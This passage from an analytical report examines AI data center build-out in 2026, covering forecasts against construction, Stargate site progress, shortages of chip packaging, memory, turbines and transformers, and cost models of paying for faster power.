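| 12 GW | Projects planned for 2026 | United States | KSST Radio; Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| 11 GW | Part of the 16 GW with no visible construction | World | Wang |
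| 5 GW | Part of the 16 GW under construction in February | World, mostly United States | Wang; Latitude Media |
| Nearly 6 GW | Capacity that opened in 2025 | World | Axios |
| 20.4 GW | Facility power at 99 large AI sites in November 2026 | Mostly United States | Epoch AI |

Sims gives the unstarted part as "another 16 GW", which would bring the plans for 2026 to at least 21 GW. This is probably a mistake for 11 GW, which added to the other 5 GW gives the 16 GW total.

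Sightline Climate's 5 GW is far below the 66 GW that the property firm JLL counted under construction in North America in mid-2026 because it covers only projects planned for 2026, while JLL included every building in progress. A large campus that will open in 2028 counts toward JLL's total but not toward the 5 GW.

The plans for 2027 are even further ahead of construction. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes a report that builders had started on 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027. Sims reports more than 25 GW planned and less than 10 GW under construction. The figures may differ because the two reports cover different regions. By either count, builders had not started on most of the capacity by the spring of 2026, though projects due late in 2027 would still have had time to start.

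### What belongs in the denominator

SemiAnalysis, a competitor of Sightline Climate that sells its own data center forecasts, thinks the list contains too many projects that were never likely to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that anyone can announce a data center cheaply, often before arranging money, power or customers. They treat a project as likely only once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and permits. Their forecasts put the rest in 2028 or later.

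Data City, a project in Texas, was planned to reach 5 GW eventually, with 300 MW opening in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public estimates mistakenly counted the full 1.2 GW in that year, which makes a delay to one 50 MW building look like a delay of 1.2 GW, 24 times its actual size.

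Knuhtsen and colleagues don't show that Sightline Climate made this mistake, but they dispute its construction figure directly. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for 2026. If they are right, Sightline Climate missed a good deal of construction, probably because companies such as Amazon don't announce every site.

SemiAnalysis also points to how little its own forecasts changed. Over the six months to June 2026, its estimate of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by about 1%, and its estimate for data centers that landlords build and rent out changed by less than 5%. This suggests that no new wave of delays had reached the projects it considered likely. It doesn't prove that the original forecasts were right, and readers can't check the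 site-by-site evidence without paying SemiAnalysis for it.

Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, and most of SemiAnalysis's examples fit that description. But QTS, a large and established developer, has also been late. It has announced almost 5 GW since January 2024. According to Latitude Media, about a quarter of that (more than 1 GW) was still under construction in February 2026, although QTS had committed to opening it by the end of 2025.

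Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, and it concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW of IT power or more. It estimates that its list covers 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. The list is a good source for how fast leading companies build once they have started. But it does not show how many announced projects never reach construction, so it would be a mistake to apply its build times to projects that have only been announced.

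### Stargate in both records

Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power, due by 2029. Fifteen months after the programme was announced, almost none of that capacity was operating.

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Stargate's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, all of it in Abilene, Texas. Six days later, Epoch AI cut this to 0.3 GW because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running. The first estimate had assumed that four of the eight buildings were operating. Thermal images from a drone, described in SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, showed heat from only two. At Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building, two buildings come to 0.29 GW. Epoch AI's estimate of the power per building was good, but its first total was too high by a factor of two because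 it counted buildings that looked finished as operating.

Cleanview reports that Crusoe, the developer, took 12 months to build the first two buildings, counting from the start of vertical construction in September 2024. That was the fastest time Cleanview had measured. Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. By September it had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to an Oracle statement cited by Baxtel, a data center directory.

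Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents on 1 November, which would mean that all eight buildings are working. But in June, Epoch AI had projected this capacity for exactly that date. The entry may just repeat that projection, and after the mistake in April it would be sensible to wait for Oracle or new images to confirm it.

The other six sites had no working capacity when researchers last reported on them. The planned figures below come from Epoch AI. The stages come from the same April report, from Cleanview for New Mexico, and from later image notes in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

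| Site | Planned facility power | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Fully operating in November 2026, if Epoch AI's entry is right |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations in April 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roofing on the first building in August 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations in spring 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Two buildings about half roofed in July 2026 |
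| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by spring 2026 |

With Abilene complete, about an eighth of the programme is operating. Epoch AI expected five of the other sites, totalling 8.1 GW, to finish in the last quarter of 2028. Until then, their first buildings are the better guide to progress. Epoch AI projected that Shackelford would begin operating on 1 January 2027. If workers finished the first roof there at the end of August, the usual 150 days from roof to operation would end in late January, making the projection slightly too early.

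The New Mexico site is in more serious doubt. Cleanview found no buildings going up there seven months after work began, whereas Crusoe had finished its first building shell in Abilene six months after clearing the land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the New Mexico site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029 because of gas pipeline permit problems, though as of this November Epoch AI still listed completion in 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right, Stargate will probably have at most about 7.4 GW at the start of 2029.

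Lost projects are hard to count because another company can take over the capacity. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Stargate's Abilene site to 2.1 GW, but Crusoe is now building the adjacent 900 MW for Microsoft. The cancellation therefore didn't change the country's total capacity.

### How capacity can double while 40% slips

An invented example shows how both kinds of headline can be true. Suppose companies opened 6 GW of data centers last year and have announced 20 GW for this year. Firm projects with land, power and permits make up 13 GW of that, and the other 7 GW exists only in press releases. By December, builders have opened 12 GW of the firm capacity, 1 GW is late, and none of the speculative 7 GW has opened.

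| | Announced | Opened | Late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm projects | 13 GW | 12 GW | 1 GW |
| Speculative projects | 7 GW | 0 GW | 7 GW |
| Total | 20 GW | 12 GW | 8 GW |

One journalist could report that 40% of the year's capacity (8 of 20) had slipped. Another could report that companies had opened twice as much capacity as the year before. A third, counting only firm projects, could report that 92% of the capacity was on time.

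The missing 8 GW affects only forecasts that needed more than 12 GW. A forecast that relied on the full 20 GW would be about nine months behind, because that is how long yearly additions would take to rise from 12 GW to 20 GW if they keep doubling every year.

Sightline Climate's own figures lead to a similar result. If 30–50% of the 16 GW slips, 8 to 11.2 GW will open in 2026, which is between a third and almost nine-tenths more than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025. The 2026 total would exceed the 2025 total unless more than about 62% of the planned capacity slipped. Wang, who works at Sightline Climate, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the record set in 2025.

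Epoch AI's data make it unlikely that only the 5 GW under construction in February opened in 2026. In that case, additions would be lower than in 2025, and sceptics would have strong evidence of a general slowdown. Epoch's estimates imply that the five largest sites alone added about 2.7 to 3 GW of IT power in the first eleven months of 2026, around half of what Sightline Climate counted worldwide in 2025. Without the unconfirmed buildings in Abilene, the increase would still be more than 2 GW.

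## Output and order records for chips, memory and power equipment

Every data center in those counts depends on a few manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and another three sell about 85% of gas turbines. A shortage at any of them can hold back developers who already have land, permits and a grid connection. The shortage can end when factories produce more, buyers find a substitute, or AI companies divert supply from other customers.

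Manufacturers discuss their order books with investors every quarter, so anyone can compare what they said about a shortage with what they later produced. But they benefit from describing demand as strong, and they rarely publish their capacity. Many of the figures below are therefore analysts' estimates or the companies' own targets.

### Advanced chip packaging

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the die at high speed. TSMC joins them using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which mounts both on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries dense, short wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic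 dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so a shortage of packaging capacity delays finished dies.

In July 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the company could make enough logic dies for its AI customers but could not package them all. He expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to double its CoWoS packaging capacity that year. In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei that the company was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and that relief would take a year and a half, which meant about March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that Liu blamed a sudden threefold jump in demand.

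Outside analysts expected less growth than TSMC did. In 2023, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year and 30–40% growth in advanced packaging capacity in 2024, according to TechPowerUp. A wafer is the silicon disc on which manufacturers make many chips at once. Later forecasts were much higher. The table compares them with the estimates Epoch AI used for 2023 to 2025 and with a TrendForce report from June 2026.

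| End of year | Earlier forecast (wafers a month) | Later estimate (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,000, made in 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | About 16,000–17,000, from the 2023 growth forecast | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 80,000, made in October 2024 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000 to 120,000, made in late 2024 | 120,000–140,000 expected |

TSMC expanded its capacity as promised. Its capacity at the end of 2024 was between two and three times the level of a year earlier, and more than twice what the 2023 growth forecast implied. In 2024 the company announced that it would expand by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which AnandTech calculated would bring capacity to more than four times the 2023 level. The latest estimates put capacity at the end of 2026 at about nine times the 2023 level. However, capacity at the end of 2025 fell somewhat short of the 80,000-wafer forecast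 that TrendForce (2024) had reported.

TSMC was too optimistic about when the CoWoS shortage would end. In October 2024 demand was still far above supply. Epoch AI dates some relief to 2025, when the share of TSMC's CoWoS output used by the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) fell from nearly all to 80–85%. Smaller chip designers had probably suffered most until then. But the relief didn't last, and in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". A month earlier, in *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), TrendForce had put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected the severe shortage to ease by 2027.

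In 2023 Liu said TSMC could meet 80% of its customers' needs, a gap of 20%. Packaging capacity had since grown to perhaps 100,000 wafers a month, about seven times the level at the end of 2023. If the two gaps are comparable, demand also grew about sevenfold. A sceptic would have been right to predict a lasting shortage of packaging but wrong to conclude that AI chip production could not grow quickly.

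Wafer counts are an imperfect measure of chip output because packages are getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now makes packages five times the area of the reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and plans to reach nine and later 14 times. Ninefold growth in wafers therefore doesn't mean nine times as many chips, although a larger package can also do more work.

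Demand is uncertain too. Wei told investors that he believes each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts add up to more than real demand because every chief executive plans to grow aggressively. American utilities have a similar problem when developers apply for power in several places. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of its customers' data centers, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

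Substitutes for CoWoS are arriving slowly. The June report expected outside packaging companies to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Intel was preparing to expand production with its competing process, EMIB-T, for chips that its customers will launch in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Wei welcomed the competition in July, since TSMC earns most of its money from making the dies and can sell more of them if other companies help with the packaging. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) reported in October that TSMC was preparing to raise CoWoS prices by 10–20%.

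### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became harder to get in 2025 as packaging became easier to get. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron estimated the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. These are sales figures, so higher prices may account for part of the increase. The four big chip designers still used nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025. By May 2026 all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

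Demand for memory grew quickly because companies bought more AI chips and each new generation of chips held more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

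Some of the extra supply was memory that Chinese buyers could no longer get because of American export controls. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to China in December 2024, almost as much as the whole world bought in an average month that year. New controls then closed most of the Chinese market, and manufacturers could sell the memory to American chip designers, who were already buying more of it. An audit of factory output would not have found this supply, because it required no extra production.

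HBM is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones and personal computers, so manufacturers can also make more memory for AI by making less for ordinary devices. In July 2026, TSMC reported that rising component prices were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets. By October, Apple had raised iPhone and MacBook prices as memory became more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable. Device makers can do little except pay more, use less memory or sell fewer devices.

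The shortage has been very profitable for memory companies. Wei said he was jealous of one competitor's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Such profits give manufacturers a strong reason to expand. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them. In June 2026, SemiMedia reported that SK Hynix aimed to double its wafer capacity.

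The objection about memory has held up better than the one about packaging, because memory is still in short supply with no clear sign of relief. Even so, the shortage limits growth rather than preventing it. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck in 2025, but chipmakers sold far more computing capacity that year than in 2024.

### Logic dies

AI companies had much less trouble getting logic dies because the same production lines also make chips for phones, personal computers and network equipment. In 2023, many buyers of those other chips were cutting orders. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year and planned capital spending near the bottom of its $32–36 billion range. Wei could promise enough logic dies during the AI boom partly because the rest of TSMC's business was weak.

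Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers and more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging and HBM, though its explorer puts their share of packaging somewhat lower for most of that year. If they needed more wafers, they could outbid other customers. Counting only the lines that already made AI chips would have missed about seven-eighths of the advanced wafer supply.

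By 2026, demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which newer AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use, had outgrown supply. TSMC is converting machines from its older 5-nanometre lines and adding three 3-nanometre plants. According to *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*, an April report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the plant in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, the one in Arizona in the second half and the one in Japan in 2028. In July, TSMC also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, though most of the plants it pays for will open too late to increase supply this year.

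TSMC's accounts suggest that AI companies mainly took new capacity and left other customers with most of what they had before. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 44% of revenue in the second quarter of 2023 to 66% three years later, while smartphones fell from 33% to 22%. But total quarterly revenue grew from $15.7 billion to $40.2 billion, so smartphone revenue rose from about $5.2 billion to $8.8 billion. TSMC's prices may also have risen, so phone makers didn't necessarily get more wafers.

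### Gas turbines

Turbine makers are expanding much more slowly than TSMC. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gathered the plans of the three largest:

- **GE Vernova** planned to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028.
- **Siemens Energy** planned to go from 17 GW in 2024 to 22 GW a year from 2025 to 2027, and to more than 30 GW by 2028.
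- **Mitsubishi Heavy Industries** planned to double production over two years but gave no figure in gigawatts.

These are targets, and delivery figures would be better evidence. Even if Siemens Energy meets its target, its output will grow about 80% in four years, while TSMC's packaging capacity will have grown about ninefold in three.

The waits of four to seven years that Newkirk and colleagues cite apply to a customer who orders a turbine now. A maker with 100 GW on order and an output of 20 GW a year would quote a new customer five years. Raising output to 24 GW a year would cut the wait only to a little over four years. In either case, the maker would be delivering turbines to earlier customers throughout the wait. A long wait can therefore rule out new turbines for one developer, as in the invented audit of a single site, without ruling them out for the country.

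American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If they get the same shares of the turbines planned for 2028, a rough estimate is that the two companies will supply nearly 16 GW to the United States that year. About 80% of that, or about 12.5 GW, would be available at peak demand. At that rate, it would take four years to supply an extra 50 GW, even if data centers got every turbine.

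Epoch AI is more optimistic because it also counts turbines that would normally go to other countries, along with solar power and data centers that cut their power use at peak times. It notes that GE Vernova described only a small share of its backlog as data center orders. AI companies could pay some of the other customers for their places in the queue. But data centers made up a much larger share of recent orders, about 65% at Siemens Energy. Those orders are at the back of the queue, where AI companies would mostly be outbidding each other.

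A buyer who can't wait for a large combined-cycle plant can choose a smaller turbine derived from a jet engine, which has a lead time of 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI gives 36 to 48 months for the combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to make steam and generate more electricity. In the few examples that Epoch AI found in government data, small turbines cost over 50% more. They also burn more fuel for the same output because they don't use their exhaust heat. Small turbines can also be in short supply, as when xAI took most of one rental company's fleet.

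By mid-2025, American factories could make 55 GW of solar panels a year, more than enough for that year's installations. A large off-grid site with panels, batteries and some gas backup might take about two years to build. But each gigawatt of panels covers around 30 square kilometres, and because panels produce no power in the dark, Epoch AI counts only about a fifth of their capacity as usable by data centers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar.

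### Transformers

A data center connected to the grid needs transformers to reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines. Buyers of high-power transformers waited 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now wait up to five years, according to Sightline Climate figures that Zhou cites from Bloomberg. AI companies want to finish a data center in under 18 months, so a developer who orders a transformer at the start could still be waiting for it three and a half years after the building is finished.

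American buyers have turned to imports. They bought fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's data. An audit limited to American factories would miss this increase. But the figures count units of different sizes and don't show how many went to data centers. Waits also remained long as imports grew, so the increase doesn't show that the shortage is over.

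Transformer imports could also stop. China supplies over 40% of American battery imports as well, so a trade dispute could affect both transformers and the batteries that can help utilities manage without them. New factories in other countries would need materials that are also scarce. Newkirk and colleagues also report multi-year backlogs for grain-oriented electrical steel, the metal in a transformer's core, and for high-voltage circuit breakers.

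Ghosh and colleagues proposed that sites open on their own power. Doing so leaves more transformers for everyone else in the meantime, but it increases demand for small turbines and batteries.

| Component | Shortage reported | Expected relief | Change in output | Who waited or paid more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC meets about 80% of needs in 2023; gap of about 20% in mid-2026 | End of 2024 or early 2025, later moved to 2027 | About ninefold from 2023 to 2026 | Smaller chip designers, later large ones too |
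| HBM | All three makers sold out | After 2027 | Sales doubled from 2024 to 2025 | Chinese buyers, and probably makers of phones and computers |
| 3-nanometre logic | Demand above supply in 2026 | New plants from 2027 to 2028 | Three more plants planned | Potentially all TSMC customers |
| Gas turbines | Waits of four to seven years | No date given | Siemens Energy plans about 80% more from 2024 to 2028 | New customers at the back of the queue |
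| Transformers | Waits of up to five years | No date given | American imports from China up more than fivefold from 2022 to 2025 | New customers, including utilities |

### How far diversion can go

An audit can be exactly right about the world's total output of a component and still badly underestimate how much of it AI companies will get. Suppose that total output grows by a factor of g, while AI's share of it changes from s₀ to s₁. The amount that goes to AI then grows by:

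g × s₁ ÷ s₀

If the output of logic wafers grows by 20% and AI's share rises from 12% to 36%, AI gets 3.6 times as many wafers (1.2 × 36 ÷ 12). An auditor who estimated total output correctly but assumed that AI's share would stay at 12% would have predicted only 20% more wafers for AI, which is too low by a factor of three.

AI companies' share of output can't exceed 100%, so diverting supply from other buyers can multiply what they get by at most 1 ÷ s₀, where s₀ is their starting share. Starting from 12% of logic wafers, they could in principle get about eight times as many without any new plants, but starting from 90% of HBM, they could get only 11% more. This helps explain why memory and packaging held back AI chip production in 2025 when logic wafers did not. Almost no other buyers were left to outbid, so nearly all further growth had to come from new production.

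In practice AI companies would reach the limit well before 100%. Other customers have long-term contracts, and those still buying at high prices need the component most. Suppliers may also want to keep these customers. Wei told investors he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market with sudden price rises. TSMC's smartphone business may also be useful if AI demand falls.

AI data centers also depend on some of the products that would lose out. They need ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and TSMC has to divide its advanced wafers between the two. TSMC reports that demand for ordinary processors is rising again as companies use AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Shifting wafers from ordinary processors to AI chips could leave some AI chips without the servers they need. Similarly, if an AI company buys a utility's place in the queue for a turbine that the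 utility had planned to use to supply other data centers, the industry as a whole gains no power.

Diverting supply from other uses can also hide a shortage for several years, but the supply left to divert can then run out quickly. Suppose AI companies used 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, and their use doubles every year while total output grows by 20% a year. Their share would be 20% in 2026, 33% in 2027, 56% in 2028 and 93% in 2029. After that, the number of wafers for AI could grow by little more than 20% a year unless manufacturers built plants faster. A sceptic who predicted a shortage of logic wafers in 2026 from the growth of total output would have been wrong, but the same calculation could be right for 2030.

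## Cost models of paying to avoid a wait

Renting gas generators can make sense for an AI company even though their power costs much more than power from a large plant. The electricity industry usually looks for the lowest price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), but an AI company also loses revenue while it waits for power. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1 kWh in an hour, worth perhaps 10 cents, and the owner could rent the chip out for a dollar or more in that time. If expensive power arrives a year or two before cheap power, income from the extra computing can easily cover the difference in price.

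### Epoch AI's argument about cost

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that most people overestimate how much a lack of power will slow American data centers. The country's electricity supply has barely grown in four decades, while China's has soared. Epoch AI thinks this is because Americans didn't want much more electricity, not because they can no longer build power plants, as pessimists infer. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly level for twenty years, and they would probably have risen if the country had been struggling to meet demand.

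Epoch AI then assumed that AI would need 100 GW by 2030 and added up what gas turbines, solar panels and flexible data centers could provide. It concluded that the country would quite likely have enough. But some of that power would be expensive, so the conclusion depends on AI companies being willing to pay for it.

Epoch AI expects them to pay because the chips in a leading data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power. If power costs 1 unit and chips cost 10, the two together cost 11. Tripling the price of power raises the total to 13, which is 18% more. In general, if chips cost k times as much as power and the price of power rises m-fold, the combined bill grows by:

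(m − 1) ÷ (k + 1)

If chips cost only five times as much as power, tripling the price of power would add 33% to their combined cost. Including buildings and staff, which this calculation leaves out, would make both percentages smaller.

A company that has spent 10 units on chips would rather pay 2 more for power than leave the chips idle. Epoch AI therefore expected power shortages to "add months — but not years — to build-out times". The argument is convincing about what companies can afford but less convincing about supply, because a buyer willing to pay triple may still find nothing for sale before 2030.

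### A year's electricity against a year's rent

Newkirk and colleagues model a site with 100,000 H100s and a design load of 131 MW. If it drew that much all year and paid 10 cents per kWh, its electricity would cost:

131,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = about $115 million

This is an upper estimate, because 131 MW is the peak the power equipment must be able to supply. The average draw, including cooling, is closer to 100 MW, which would cost about $88 million.

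For the value of the computing, the researchers use an index of H100 rental prices, which stood at $2.40 per chip-hour in May 2025. A year without power therefore loses:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = about $2.1 billion

The lost rent is 18 times the upper figure for electricity. Tripling the price of electricity would add $230 million a year, so the rent from opening one year earlier would cover that increase for about nine years, before discounting. Rents may have changed since May 2025, but even at $1.00 an hour, the bottom of the range that Newkirk and colleagues tested, a year's rent is $876 million, well above the added cost of electricity.

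Counting all of the rent as a loss overstates the loss for a developer who has not bought the chips yet, because that developer still has the money and can buy newer chips later. In the 2024 online discussion of power plants, one participant assumed that an H100 loses $8,000 in value in a year. On that assumption, a developer who delays the order avoids $800 million of depreciation, plus the year's electricity bill. The loss falls to about $1.2 billion, less whatever the developer saves on buildings and staff. That is still more than ten times the electricity bill.

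### The speed-adjusted cost of energy

Newkirk and colleagues turned this reasoning into a price per kilowatt-hour. They compared four ways to power the site at 4,317 points across the contiguous United States:

- a grid connection
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC)
- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)

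Each design had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours. One of the two solar designs converts electricity to alternating current (AC) and back, as ordinary solar-powered sites do because the grid and most buildings use AC. The conversion wastes some electricity and requires expensive inverters. The other design skips it, since panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, and this lowered the lifetime cost of energy by 18% on average. At a site in West Texas, the cost fell from 33 to 27 cents per kWh, saving $570 million over the life of the system.

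Even 27 cents is a high price, and the grid usually wins on the cost of electricity alone. The researchers then added the rent that the owner loses before the site opens:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power supply + lost rent) ÷ energy delivered

They add up each quantity over the same 27 years and discount it by 7% a year, so early losses count for more than later fuel bills. The table applies a simplified version of the formula to the West Texas site, assuming an average load of 100 MW and an invented grid price of 10 cents. All costs are in cents per kWh.

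| Power supply | Wait | Electricity | Lost rent at $2.40 | Total | Total with rent at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 27 | 43 | 70 | 45 |
| Grid, short queue | 3 years | 10 | 67 | 77 | 38 |
| Grid, long queue | 5 years | 10 | 125 | 135 | 62 |

Solar electricity costs 17 cents more than grid electricity in this example. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, avoiding one year of waiting is worth more than 24 cents, so solar is the better choice even compared with the short queue. At $1.00, it is better only compared with the long queue. The break-even rent for the short queue is about $1.65. In the researchers' full comparison of DC solar with the grid, the median break-even rent across the country was $1.61.

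After including lost rent, Newkirk and colleagues found that DC solar was the cheapest design in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid was cheapest where electricity was cheap and the queue was short, as in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial customers pay less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and wait about three years. Gas was cheapest almost nowhere, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. Shortening the assumed wait for a gas plant from four years to three reduced DC solar's share to 55%, with gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

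The cost of solar depends less on a location's total sunshine than on its longest run of cloudy days, since the batteries have to last through it. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight in a year, but solar power costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. Higher reliability also becomes expensive. Supplying power for 99% of hours instead of 90% allows extra computing worth about 20 cents per kWh. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only about a tenth as much value, which did not cover the cost of the increase at any site.

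### Assumptions behind the 85%

The result depends most on construction times. Newkirk and colleagues assume 24 months for solar everywhere and about four years for gas. For the grid, they estimate a data center's wait from the median time that power plants took to get through each region's queue, which ranges from two and a half to five years. An error of one year in any of these can matter more than a large error in the price of equipment. Speeding up gas by one year changed which option came out best in about a third of the country.

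Gas could be faster still, because small turbines can arrive in much less than the 36 months the researchers allow. If a gas plant could open in two years, solar would lose its speed advantage, and gas would probably be the better choice in most places, because at large sites it is usually cheaper than solar before counting lost rent. The model also leaves out rented turbines, which powered both Colossus sites, and sites that open on their own power and join the grid later.

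Several other assumptions favour solar. One is that the developer finds land without delay, although a large site would need hundreds or thousands of acres. Another is that suppliers deliver DC equipment in quantity, although engineers have yet to settle the standards and some of the protective equipment isn't on the market. An important assumption in the grid's favour is that its customers pay nothing extra for new substations and power lines.

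The 85% figure is a share of the map, with an empty stretch of Nevada weighted the same as Northern Virginia, so it doesn't mean that 85% of planned data centers should switch to solar.

The model shows only what would pay under these assumptions, and Colossus and Stargate's Abilene site both started on gas instead. Rented turbines may have been faster, or land and untested equipment may be bigger obstacles than the model allows. Either explanation is more likely than developers being slow to adopt an unfamiliar design, because they have strong reasons to want power quickly.

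### Flexible demand and the Duke study

Developers might also avoid part of the wait by using the grid's idle capacity outside peak hours. According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if data centers cut back enough at peak hours to reduce their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they reduced it by 1%.

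Suppose a regional grid can supply 100 GW and has 5 GW of flexible data centers. On a very hot afternoon, everyone else needs 97 GW, so the data centers cut their use from 5 GW to 3 GW for a couple of hours. Most cuts are partial like this one, so they add up slowly. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, but the Duke researchers expected operators to spread it over about 85 hours. A cut of 0.5% makes room for roughly 100 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes this cut as average reductions of 25%, lasting two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year.

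Giving up four times as much electricity makes room for only about 66% more data centers, because each added gigawatt of demand exceeds the grid's spare capacity in more hours.

For the site with 100,000 chips, a cut of 0.25% would cost about $5 million a year in lost rent, and a cut of 1% about $21 million. Both are far less than the $2.1 billion that a year's delay would cost. Google has already agreed to reduce demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee.

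The 76 GW may not all be available. Epoch AI itself warns that the estimates may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried flexible demand at anything near 100 GW. The total also covers many regional grids, and a developer in Santa Clara can't use spare capacity in Texas. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the favourable account for the Council on Foreign Relations, also runs Emerald AI, which develops software for making data centers flexible.

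The grid operator PJM met strong opposition when it tried to put the idea into practice. It offered to exempt data centers from capacity charges, the fees that pay power plants to be available at peak times, if they agreed to have their power cut first in an emergency. If too few volunteered, PJM would require participation. Data center companies complained that they would get worse service than existing customers, who had no such duty. Utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create what amounted to a new class of retail service. Epoch AI attributes most of the resistance to the details of this plan rather than to flexible demand in general.

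The exemption was also a weak incentive. At PJM's latest capacity price, $325 per megawatt per day, a 131 MW site would pay about $15.5 million a year, or 0.7% of what its chips could earn. A developer would accept power cuts to open a year earlier, but would gain very little from accepting them if its site already had a firm connection.

PJM has since drafted rules that link faster connection to flexibility. On 16 November 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, to approve a transmission service that PJM could interrupt and a 12-month study that would cover large new customers and power plants together. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM expects to take the first applications for the study in late November 2027. If the study takes the full year, the first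 developers will get results in late 2028.

### High prices and slow supply in PJM

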